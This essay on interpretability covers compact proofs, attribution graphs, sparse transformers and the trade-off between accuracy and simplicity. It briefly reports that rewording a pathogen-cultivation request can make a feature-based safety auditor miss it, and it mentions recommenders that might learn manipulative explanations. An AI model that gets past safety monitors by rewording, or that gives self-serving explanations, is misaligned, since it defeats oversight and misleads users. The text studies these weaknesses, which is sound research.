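There are $2^{1000}$ possible black-and-white pictures with 1,000 pixels, so a table with a yes-or-no answer for each one would take $2^{1000}$ bits. A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes only about $2^{34}$ bits to write down. Almost no function of 1,000 pixels has a description that short, so the function a trained network computes must already have unusual structure. We therefore can't tell from a count of all functions whether the network has an even shorter description.

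If most settings of a network's weights give different functions, most of these functions have no exact description much shorter than the weights, because there are far fewer short descriptions than functions. But training doesn't pick weights at random, so a trained network may be an exception. The complexity gap theorem applies to every network, but using it requires knowing the length of the network's shortest program, which no general method can calculate.

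Rao describes two kinds of structure that allow shorter explanations. If a short program computes the function, that program is itself a short and perfect explanation. An explanation can also be shorter if the data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Suppose each input lies between 0 and 1, and the output never changes by more than the distance between two points in the input space. One way to approximate the function is to divide that space into boxes and give one value for each box. For a maximum error of 0.1, this takes five boxes with one input but about a trillion with ten. If the data have 1,000 inputs but lie on a ten-dimensional surface, the number of boxes grows as (1/maximum error) to the power of 10 instead of 1,000.

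These figures describe one way of writing an explanation, and some functions have much shorter ones. The function $f(x)=x_1$ takes one symbol to write, however many other inputs there are. Rao also gives a minimum error for explanations of smooth functions, but that minimum can't hold for every smooth function, because $f(x)=x_1$ is smooth and has a short explanation with no error.

Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. The proof measures error by the worst case, so even one wrong yes-or-no answer counts as a complete failure. Rao recommends that regulators instead specify what an explanation is for, which inputs it has to cover and how much error is acceptable. An explanation for one loan applicant, for example, might only have to hold for similar applicants.

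### Choosing between error and length

When the simple formula replaces the complicated one, faithfulness no longer matters, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up. One method is to minimise a *penalised objective*:

$$\text{error}(f) + \lambda \times \text{size}(f).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the amount of error that each extra node has to remove to be worth including. Here are three formulas with invented figures:

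| Size | Error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 0.018 |

Going from size 5 to size 9 adds four nodes and reduces the error by 0.08, which is worthwhile if the weight per node, $\lambda$, is below 0.02. Going from size 9 to size 25 adds 16 nodes and reduces the error by only 0.002, which is worthwhile only if $\lambda$ is below 0.000125. Size 9 is therefore the best of the three for any $\lambda$ between these two values.

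If a search found only these three formulas, they would all be on the *Pareto front*, because none is both simpler and more accurate than another. A formula of size 12 with an error of 0.03 would not be on it, because the formula of size 9 is both simpler and more accurate. A formula of size 7 with an error of 0.07 would be on the front, but no value of $\lambda$ would select it, because $\lambda$ would have to be below 0.015 for it to beat the formula of size 5 and above 0.025 for it to beat the formula of size 9. This is one reason to look at the whole front before choosing a formula.

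The symbolic regression program PySR keeps the best formula it has found at each size and then recommends one. It gives each formula a score by comparing it with the next simpler one:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\ln(\text{error of simpler formula}) - \ln(\text{error of this formula})}{\text{increase in size}}.$$

In the invented example, size 9 scores $\ln(0.10/0.02)/4$, or about 0.40, and size 25 scores $\ln(0.02/0.018)/16$, or about 0.007. According to its *API Reference*, PySR by default picks the highest-scoring formula among those whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest. The limit here is 0.027, which excludes size 5, so PySR would pick size 9.

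If the longest formula had an error of 0.01 instead, the limit would be 0.015. This would exclude the size 9 formula, and PySR would choose the size 25 formula even though its score was only 0.04. The factor of 1.5 is a convention, and whether 50% more error is acceptable depends on the use. PySR prints the whole list, so a user who disagrees with the recommendation can use another formula from it to make predictions.

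Other PySR defaults affect how simple the result is. PySR allows at most 30 nodes by default, so it would never return the 40-node network described at the start. It also applies no direct penalty on size by default. Instead, it tracks how common each size is during the search so that it explores formulas of all sizes. Users can count a sine as two nodes instead of one. They can also forbid one function inside another, which makes sense given how badly survey respondents did with nested functions.

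### Does a simple model have to be less accurate?

Rudin and colleagues argue that in many applications a simple model costs little or no accuracy. Their argument rests on the *Rashomon set*, the set of models that are almost as accurate as the best one, $f^*$:

$$\{f : \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f^*) + \varepsilon\}.$$

Many different models can be almost equally accurate on the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. If the set of such models is large, it may well include a simple one. It is reasonable to include models that score slightly below the best, because tests are imprecise. When a model is right about 70% of 1,000 test cases, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a one-point lead over another model may be due to chance.

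*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) measures the size of the set of accurate models as a fraction of all models in a class. Suppose that fraction is 1% and the class contains 1,000 simple models. If each simple model had an independent 1% chance of being accurate enough, the chance that none was accurate enough would be about one in 23,000. But simple models might be systematically worse than the others, so this calculation only shows why a large set is encouraging. Semenova and colleagues also suggest a quick check before searching for a simple model, which is to run several very different methods on the data. If they perform about equally well, a simple and accurate model is more likely to exist.

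Rudin's best-known example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use, draws on a questionnaire with more than a hundred questions. On data from Florida, a rule list with three conditions was about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Both models are right only about two-thirds of the time. Many causes of arrest aren't in the records, so a more complicated model can improve accuracy only a little.

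Simple models are much less accurate than neural networks at classifying images. The CIFAR-10 collection contains small colour pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and people can label nearly all of them correctly. A linear model of the pixels gets about 40% right, while the best neural networks get more than 99%. Even the linear model has 30,730 parameters, so its equation is long. For text, nobody has found a short formula that comes close to writing fluently.

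Rudin makes the claim about accuracy mainly for data whose inputs are already meaningful, such as age or number of offences. For images, Rudin and colleagues have built networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, such as a bird's head with the head of a known species. These networks are nearly as accurate as ordinary ones, and a person can inspect the comparisons. But the layers that measure how alike the parts are have millions of weights, so the whole model is no shorter than an ordinary network.

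The two sides are therefore mostly talking about different tasks. A short model may be accurate on a table of medical or financial records, so it is worth looking for one before settling for a black box. For images and text, the evidence so far suggests that small models are much less accurate than large ones.

### What the benchmarks compare

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is the largest recent comparison of readable methods. It tests nine methods for predicting numbers and seven for predicting yes-or-no outcomes across 216 real tabular data sets.

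For predicting numbers, the best method by average rank was the *explainable boosting machine*, which adds up a curve for each input and, in this benchmark, at most two interactions between pairs. Symbolic regression, run with PySR, was in the next group, but the difference between the two methods' actual accuracies was not statistically significant. Ordinary linear models, the simplest form, were near the bottom. They were less accurate here, but a formula or a set of curves recovered much of the lost accuracy.

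For yes-or-no outcomes, the boosting machine had a slight lead and the naive Bayes method was clearly worst, but the other methods had no stable order. This resembles the sign that Semenova and colleagues look for, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because methods can have similar results over many data sets and still differ on each one. The benchmark results did include noticeable gaps between the best and worst methods on individual data sets.

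Symbolic regression did very well on small data sets but fell behind other methods as the number of examples grew. Tripling the time limit from 300 to 900 seconds on ten large data sets hardly changed its accuracy. The chosen formulas stayed very small however much data there was, so the researchers suspect that PySR's selection rule penalises length too heavily. They didn't repeat the benchmark with a more lenient rule, which would have tested this directly.

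More computing time can also make a model simpler with little loss of accuracy. One method searches for the best small decision tree instead of choosing one question at a time. Its trees were much smaller than ordinary ones and only slightly less accurate, but took about a hundred times as long to train.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested no black-box models, so it doesn't show what a user gives up by choosing a readable model instead. It cites a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues that found strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though that study concentrated on additive models.

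La Cava and colleagues (2021) introduced SRBench, a benchmark for symbolic regression, in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance*. They tested 14 symbolic methods and seven other machine-learning methods on 252 problems. On data without a known formula, the symbolic regression program Operon was at least as accurate as boosted trees, a strong black-box method. Operon's formulas typically had several dozen nodes, compared with thousands in the boosted trees.

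About half of the data sets in that part of SRBench came from one family of artificial formulas, which probably favours programs that look for formulas. A formula with "several dozen nodes" is also longer than the small network from the start, which few people would call readable. Other programs return much shorter or longer formulas, as Yu and colleagues found with PySR and AI Feynman. In *Call for Action* (2025), Aldeia, Zhang and colleagues nearly doubled the number of methods in SRBench and found that none was best on every data set.

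### From a loan equation to a tally

Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, measured the loss of accuracy and the loss of faithfulness on the same models. They began with an equation that multiplies powers of the inputs:

$$z = \alpha\, x_1^{\beta_1} x_2^{\beta_2} \cdots x_m^{\beta_m}.$$

A logistic curve turns $z$ into the probability of default or fraud. For one set of loans the product had 42 inputs, so the equation hid nothing but was very tedious to read. The researchers then made four simpler versions:

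- The *pruned equation* keeps only the inputs with the largest exponents.
- The *directional rule* keeps those inputs but replaces every exponent with +1 or −1.
- The *scorecard* asks whether each input is above or below its median and gives one to five points for the riskier answer.
- The *tally* asks the same questions but gives one point for each.

Suppose the exponents are 1.4 for the share of available credit in use, −0.9 for months in work and −0.4 for age. The scorecard gives five points for high credit use, three for a short time in work and one for being young. An applicant who uses a lot of credit and has been in work only briefly, but isn't young, gets eight points on the scorecard and two on the tally. The scorecard's threshold is six and the tally's is two, so both flag the applicant as risky.

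The table shows two results for each version. PR-AUC measures accuracy and is 1 if a model ranks every bad case above every good one. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of bad cases. Kendall's $\tau_b$ measures faithfulness to the full equation and is 1 if the two rankings are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Data | Random ranking | Full equation | Pruned | Directional | Scorecard | Tally |
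|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 0.101 | 0.886 / 1 | 0.885 / 0.846 | 0.642 / 0.568 | 0.329 / 0.206 | 0.300 / 0.196 |
| Account fraud | 0.094 | 0.647 / 1 | 0.647 / 0.845 | 0.639 / 0.831 | 0.333 / 0.670 | 0.291 / 0.656 |
| Credit default | 0.221 | 0.380 / 1 | 0.377 / 0.820 | 0.381 / 0.744 | 0.303 / 0.375 | 0.334 / 0.530 |
| Card fraud | 0.002 | 0.677 / 1 | 0.675 / 0.698 | 0.621 / 0.614 | 0.018 / 0.259 | 0.017 / 0.406 |

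Pruning lowered accuracy by at most 0.003 by these figures, although the text reports a loss of 0.008 for account fraud. In one fit to the loan data, pruning reduced the number of inputs from 42 to seven. The pruned equations were less faithful than their accuracy suggests, with $\tau_b$ between 0.70 and 0.85.

The directional rule for credit default is as accurate as the full equation, but its $\tau_b$ with the equation is only 0.744. Ignoring ties, the two put about one pair of borrowers in eight in opposite orders. A bank could use the rule instead of the equation without losing accuracy, but the rule would often be wrong as an explanation of the equation.

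Scorecards and tallies were much less accurate, mostly because they replace each measurement with a yes or no. A tally with seven conditions has only eight possible totals, so it can't distinguish among most borrowers. The researchers also fixed every cut at the median instead of looking for the best one, so, as they acknowledge, the results don't show how well a carefully designed scorecard would do. The scorecard keeps more information than the tally, yet for credit default it was less accurate and less faithful.

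A simplified rule can also give an input far more influence than it had in the original equation. In one equation for account fraud, the customer's sex hardly mattered, with an exponent of 0.01 compared with 0.56 for the number of accounts sharing an internet address. The tally made from that equation flags fraud only when all four of its conditions hold. One condition is that the sex indicator equals 1, so the tally can never flag customers of the other sex.

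Lumadjeng and colleagues found that they could often predict how faithful the directional rule would be before building it. They calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the logarithms of the two scores from the exponents and the training data, then convert it:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho.$$

For two uncorrelated inputs whose logarithms vary equally, exponents of 2 and 1 give a predicted faithfulness of about 0.80, while 10 and 1 give 0.56, because treating both inputs as equally important distorts the second equation more. The predictions were off by an average of 0.017 on three of the four data sets. They were much less accurate on the fourth, account fraud, where many customers had tied scores.

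Lumadjeng and colleagues also tried keeping the equation short during training instead of cutting it down afterwards. The resulting equations used 3 to 12 inputs and were slightly more accurate than the full ones on all four data sets, with scores of 0.889, 0.651, 0.381 and 0.691. This supports Rudin's view that a model can be simple without being less accurate, though the study didn't compare its equations with a black-box model.

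Lumadjeng and colleagues surveyed 36 respondents about the four simplified versions and analysed the answers of 34 by profession. For every version, including the pruned equation, 92% to 100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. The respondents rated the other three versions as easier to understand than the pruned equation, but the questions were too easy to show whether they understood them better.

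The 14 respondents with a background in finance or risk chose the directional rule for practical use in 57% of cases and a scorecard or tally in 29%. For the 20 AI researchers, the figures were 18% and 72%. None of the respondents knew how accurate the versions were, so we can't tell how many would have kept their choice after seeing how much accuracy it lost.

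## When the explanation of a neural network is itself long

Pruning cut one of the loan equations from 42 inputs to seven with almost no loss of accuracy. Nobody knows how to do the same to a large language model. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* therefore try to describe the algorithm that a trained network carries out, rather than find a shorter equation for it. A programmer might similarly describe what an undocumented program does without reciting its code.

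Most of these descriptions refer to features and circuits. A *feature* is a pattern of activity inside the network that corresponds to something a person can name, such as an opening quotation mark or a pregnancy. Researchers prefer features to single units because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A *circuit* is a part of the network that can produce some behaviour without the rest. A description in these terms can be far shorter than the equation, but it may cover only a little of what the network does and can take a lot of work to find.

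### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a way to measure how much such a description explains. They trained 151 very small *transformers*, the kind of network behind language models, to read a sequence of four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network had 8,320 parameters and a different random starting point. On average, the trained networks were right on 99.92% of sequences.

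These networks all work in much the same way. A transformer uses *attention*, which gives each number in the sequence a share, with the shares adding up to 1. Here the share of a number $t_i$ is roughly

$$\frac{e^{1.24\,t_i}}{e^{1.24\,t_1}+e^{1.24\,t_2}+e^{1.24\,t_3}+e^{1.24\,t_4}},$$

so a number gets about 3.4 times the share of the number just below it. For the sequence 20, 49, 50, 3, the share of 50 is about 78% and that of 49 about 22%, with almost nothing left for the other two. The network then copies what it attends to, and the answer is 50. One sentence describes the whole method: give larger numbers exponentially more attention, and copy the number that gets the most.

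To find out how much this sentence explains, Gross and colleagues used it to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. Each proof consists of a short mathematical argument and a long calculation. The argument shows that the calculation never gives a result higher than the true accuracy, whatever the network's parameters. A computer then does the calculation with the actual parameters. Nearly all the length is in the calculation, so they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

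The longest proof runs the network on all $64^4$ sequences, about 16.8 million, and counts the right answers, which requires no understanding of the network. A shorter proof uses a fact about networks of this form. Take the sequence 12, 30, 50, 7. If the network is right on every sequence that ends in 7, contains 50 and has at most one other distinct number, either 12 or 30, then it is also right on this one. The computer therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. The shortest proofs use the whole description, including the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

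The table gives averages over the 151 networks. The last column is the time a person would need at ten seconds per operation.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 45 million years |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million | 11 years |
| Use the whole description | 70.2% | 2 million | 8 months |

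Understanding the network makes the proof about 67 million times shorter, but the guaranteed accuracy falls to 70%, even though the network is right 99.9% of the time. The guarantee is lower because the description of the network leaves out many small effects, and the proof must allow for them doing as much harm as possible.

Some of that harm is impossible, and a careful proof can rule it out. Suppose one part of a network contributes $y$ and another contributes $10-y+z$, where $y$ lies between 0 and 10 and $z$ between −0.1 and 0.1. The total is at least 9.9. A proof that finds the lowest value of each part separately and adds them gets −0.1, because it sets $y$ to 0 in the first part and to 10 in the second. Moving $10-y$ into the first part before taking the lowest values gives the correct 9.9. A similar trick raised the guarantee from 35% to 70% with about the same amount of computation.

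Other errors are harder to rule out. The attention scores come from multiplying several tables of numbers. If a proof simplifies each table separately, it has to assume that the small errors combine in the worst possible way, so its limit on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up. If they are right, some of what makes a network accurate has no short explanation, even when people understand its main method well.

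They also estimated how many numbers a person would still need to describe the network's behaviour completely, if the proof's assumptions hold. Without any description, a person would need about a billion, one score for each of the 64 possible answers to each sequence. With the whole description, a person would still need about 8,000, nearly as many as the network has parameters. The one-sentence description summarises the method well but can't replace the network.

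### Proofs for larger networks

Researchers can use compact proofs to compare explanations as well as networks. Wu and colleagues (2025) studied networks that had learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups. With a more detailed explanation, they could prove a better guarantee in a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for judging any account of a network's mechanism, because the guarantee reflects how accurate the account is and the proof's length reflects how simple the account is.

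The cost in human time has been a serious obstacle, since somebody had to write a proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how a computer could, in principle, construct the proof from a *crosscoder*. This is a second network that learns to rewrite the activity in all of a model's layers as one list of features. The proof follows the error of this rewriting from layer to layer:

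$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l.$$

Here $\varepsilon_l$ is an upper bound on the error at layer $l$, $K_l$ is the largest factor by which that layer can magnify a difference, and $\delta_l$ is the new error that the layer adds. If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is 10.23. The real error may be far smaller, because a layer seldom magnifies every difference as much as it could.

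Part of the new error comes from the same problem of interacting inputs, because several features can affect one unit at once. In a small language model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature at a unit accounted for only 30% of the features' combined size on average. Penalising this overlap during training raised the figure to 80%, while the crosscoder's overall error rose by about 20%. Even so, the method gives a useful guarantee only for certain single layers, and the errors for the whole model are too large for the guarantee to have any value.

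### A graph for each prompt

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have studied much larger networks by giving up on proof. *Circuit Tracing* describes their method, which replaces the least readable parts of a language model with a network of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then draw an *attribution graph* for one prompt, which shows how the active features influence one another and the answer.

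*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a medical example with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea, and asks which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, features for the patient's condition activate features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which then activate features for its other symptoms. When researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits its alternative diagnosis of a bile-duct or gallbladder problem. Anyone who understood the graph could have expected this kind of change.

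This explanation is short enough to follow, but it covers only one prompt. Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among those successes. They report that understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours. At three hours each, someone working full time could study fewer than 700 prompts a year.

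The graphs also leave much unexplained. In tests on an 18-layer model, the replacement network's most likely next word matched the original's only about half the time. To make the two agree exactly on a chosen prompt, researchers add everything the features miss as unexplained error terms and copy the attention from the original model. Because the attention is copied, a graph doesn't show why the model attended to one word and not another. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the model's steps.

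The length of an explanation should include the definitions of its features. The public dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has about 2.5 million features, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). Reading their labels at one minute each would take a person about 21 working years. Unlike Feynman's $U$, these definitions save work, because the same features appear in many graphs and a reader needs only the ones in the graph being read. But the saving depends on a feature meaning the same thing from one prompt to the next.

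*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests whether rewording a request changes which features are active in a replacement network. In one example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features for growing bacteria. After a small rewording, features for workplace culture dominate, so a safety auditor who looked only at the features would let the request through.

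Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 strongest features before and after each rewording. After one word was replaced with a synonym, one replacement network for GPT-2 kept only eight or nine of the 20 in its worst layer, while one for Gemma 2 2B kept about 15. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the GPT-2 network kept about two. Ladner and Althoff also used formal verification at one layer of GPT-2 to find how many features are certain to survive any choice of synonyms. They could guarantee only two or three, though more may survive in practice.

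The instability may come from GPT-2 rather than the replacement network. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction in 21% of the single-synonym cases, and a faithful explanation should change when the model's reasoning does. Ladner and Althoff retrained the replacement network to follow the model more closely, which reduced the guaranteed limit on its error by about 90%, but the features remained nearly as unstable. A longer or more accurate dictionary won't make the explanation stable if the model isn't.

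### Networks trained to have few connections

Training can also make the network easier to explain from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a network's weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark.

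For each task, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%, with every unit outside the circuit held at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predict code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and attention copies the type to the place where the text ends. Earlier work that Gao and colleagues cite needed circuits with thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections.

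Gao and colleagues' best evidence of understanding comes from a circuit that determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and chooses two if the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list. Two opening brackets among ten symbols give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, the same as one among 20. The researchers therefore expected the network to close long nested lists with only one bracket, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same error.

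They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day of a researcher's time for each. Even then, each explanation covers only what the circuit does in one task. For example, the main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine of them.

Such networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as an ordinary network of the same ability. Removing more connections from a network of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger network can improve both, but nobody has yet kept the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce a model as capable as the best ordinary ones.

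*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, unlike the weights of ordinary networks. This brings sparse networks closer to Lipton's decomposability, although a reader might still be unable to predict what thousands of weights do together.

### A network with 432 parameters

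Ordinary training can produce a network that is hard to explain even when it is tiny. *AlgZoo* describes a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has released. ARC's researchers have worked longest on the networks that take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

With only two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, the second largest is simply the smaller. ARC's researchers built a network by hand that always finds it. After reading both numbers, its two units hold

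$$a=\max(0,\;x_2-x_1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad b=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2).$$

The score for "first" is $a-b$ and the score for "second" is $b-a$. If the numbers are 3 and 5, then $a=2$ and $b=0$, so "first" wins by 2 to −2. A trained network with the same ten parameters works nearly the same way and is wrong about once in 13,000 sequences.

ARC sets an unusually strict standard for explaining such a network. The network's accuracy must be estimated by reasoning from its parameters, without running the network on sample inputs. The explanation also shouldn't rely on unexplained coincidences, which ARC measures in bits. Finding that a parameter is positive counts as one bit, because it could equally well have been negative. Finding that two numbers agree to one part in 2,048 counts as 11. The coincidences in the explanation of the trained ten-parameter network total about 40 bits. ARC considers a network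 fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to its parameters, and it seems plausible that this network meets that condition.

A network with 32 parameters finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy, and ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network too. The next network its researchers studied in depth has 432 parameters and 16 units, and finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out roughly what five of the units do. One, for example, holds the largest of the numbers that came before the latest one. They used this idea to build a network with 22 units that reaches 99%, but they couldn't show that the trained network works the same way. Most of the other 11 units have too many connections to separate, and the small errors in each approximation add up, as they did in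 the compact proofs.

The parameters of this network would fit on one page. Calculating its answer to one sequence takes about 5,200 operations, or about 15 hours at ten seconds each. The equation is short enough to print and work by hand, but researchers who specialize in such networks still couldn't fully explain why the network works, because they knew of no structure that would let them treat groups of parameters as single units.

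ARC's standard could be considered too strict, since someone who knows what five units do understands part of the network, and few people would require an explanation to predict accuracy more efficiently than a test could. But ARC argues that language models can easily do these tasks, so fully understanding one would require explanations at least this hard. In August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described networks of this size as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

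### Does a large model need a long explanation?

Some of the length seems unavoidable, because a complete explanation of a model has to include the facts it has learned, and there can be millions of them. For example, researchers traced how several language models complete the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and found that the models first recall Texas and then its capital. This method can be described in one sentence, but a full account of how the models answer such questions also has to include which cities they place in which states.

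People can understand an explanation that consists of a simple method and a long, orderly table, just as they can understand how a telephone directory works without memorising it. It is harder to tell whether the methods themselves are simple. Gao and colleagues expect their approach to produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour, and they think capable models may work in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". The counting argument doesn't settle this, because training doesn't choose functions at random.

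Researchers who expect long explanations usually recommend trying to explain less of the model. Gao and colleagues suggest building a sparse model of one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, rather than of a whole large model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes this "pragmatic" approach from an "ambitious" one that aims at complete understanding. It also lists false confidence among the risks of partial or incorrect understanding. An auditor who understands how a model refuses dangerous requests in one setting may wrongly assume that it refuses them the same way everywhere.

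The more ambitious researchers hope to find structure that makes a long explanation manageable. *Returning to ARC*, by the group's executive director, calls its search for mechanistic explanations "an ambitious bet". Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, treat explanation as a trade-off between faithfulness and complexity. They rearrange a model into simpler parts without changing what it computes, and they derive a condition under which compressing the formal description is guaranteed to give a more concise explanation. This gives a precise reason why some ways of dividing a network are better than others. But the guarantee covers only formal complexity, and readers found some formulas much harder than others of similar size, so explanations still need to be tested on readers.

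Better vocabulary helps a reader who has learned it, as sine helps an engineer. A specialist could easily learn a few dozen new concepts, but the Gemma dictionary contains 2.5 million, many times more than the number of words an educated adult knows.

So far the evidence favours the more modest aim. The successes with language models concern single prompts or narrow tasks, and *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of its work, says that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do. But these results reflect present methods, and none of them proves that a shorter explanation doesn't exist.

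### If a machine reads the explanation

A computer could read a long explanation for people, and researchers have begun to automate this work. *ADAG* (2026) traces the influences inside a model as a graph, sorts the model's components into 64 groups and has a language model describe each group. Researchers previously interpreted such graphs by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* has a language model pick out the concepts in a prompt and write four or five variations on it, which can help show what a feature responds to. These tools may reduce the hours each prompt takes, but a person's understanding then depends on the tool's output.

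A person who sees only the final result may know something important about the network without understanding how it works. With a compact proof, for example, a reader can follow the short argument that the calculation never overstates the accuracy, and can trust a computer to carry out the two million operations. The reader then knows that the network is right at least 70% of the time, much as mathematicians know that four colours are enough for any map. ARC's researchers want algorithms that find explanations and use them to estimate whatever people need to know. They describe this approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", "but perhaps not" interpretability.

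A summary gives the person more to work with, but like any other short explanation it loses detail, and it may also contain the machine's mistakes. The person can test it without trusting the machine. Suppose an assistant reports that a model's features for pre-eclampsia are active. The person predicts what will happen if those features are suppressed, then has someone suppress them. If such predictions keep coming true, the person understands that part of the model, whoever wrote the summary. Such a test can still miss behaviour that is rare or that the summary never mentioned.

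An assistant could also keep the whole explanation and answer questions about it. The person would then be like a mathematician who relies on specialists for most of the classification of finite simple groups. They could come to understand any part they asked about, but only as much as they had time to ask about, and they would have to know what to ask. The mathematician can at least expect the specialists to explain their reasoning to one another. If the assistant is a large language model, the person would be relying on one network that nobody can read for an accurate account of another. Using several assistants would help only if they didn't all make the same mistakes.

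An operator who has to decide when to overrule a system might be well served by a reliable warning and a one-sentence reason. But the operator would then be trusting the machine assistant that interprets the model, and somebody has to establish that the assistant deserves that trust. Calling the original model interpretable to the operator because a machine can interpret it would be misleading.

### What if explanation loses the race?

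Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that explanation will probably never catch up with the growth of models, but that this matters less than people fear. Sarkar reasons that too much information overwhelms people, so explanations can't grow along with models and have to compress more and more. Anything short of a full list of parameters and activity omits some of what went into a prediction, and the explanation of a larger model has to omit more.

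Looking at the training data instead wouldn't solve the problem. Sarkar calculates that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to get through the text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

Sarkar gives several reasons not to despair, beginning with how people explain themselves. An employee who arrives late says that the bus was cancelled and doesn't describe the state of their brain. This satisfies the employer because it answers the question the employer had in mind. Models can also be useful before anyone explains them, or even when they are wrong. Astronomers predicted the planets' movements for centuries with a theory that put the earth at the centre. Explanations also take labour and computing time, and most uses of technology are mundane. Sarkar cites interviews and diary studies in which people who used media recommendations and search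 suggestions rarely wanted an explanation.

An explanation of a particular behaviour does not have to lose more as the model grows. A network with eight billion parameters might find the largest of four numbers by the same method as the one with 8,320, and the same sentence would then explain both equally well. The claim that explanations must lose more is more convincing when they cover everything a model does, because larger models usually do more.

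The late employee's explanation is also easier to judge than a neural network's, because the employer knows how buses and people work and can check whether the bus ran. Someone who receives an explanation from a model may have no comparable knowledge of how the model works inside. Sarkar also recognises the danger that a recommendation system might learn to give whatever explanations keep people using it.

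Sarkar accepts that explanation is essential where mistakes can do serious harm, as in diagnosing disease or predicting whether someone will reoffend, and notes that a general model may do both mundane and high-risk work. Someone who asks such a model to tidy up an email can judge the result and loses little by not knowing how the model produced it, but a doctor who asks it about a patient may not learn that the answer was wrong until after the treatment.
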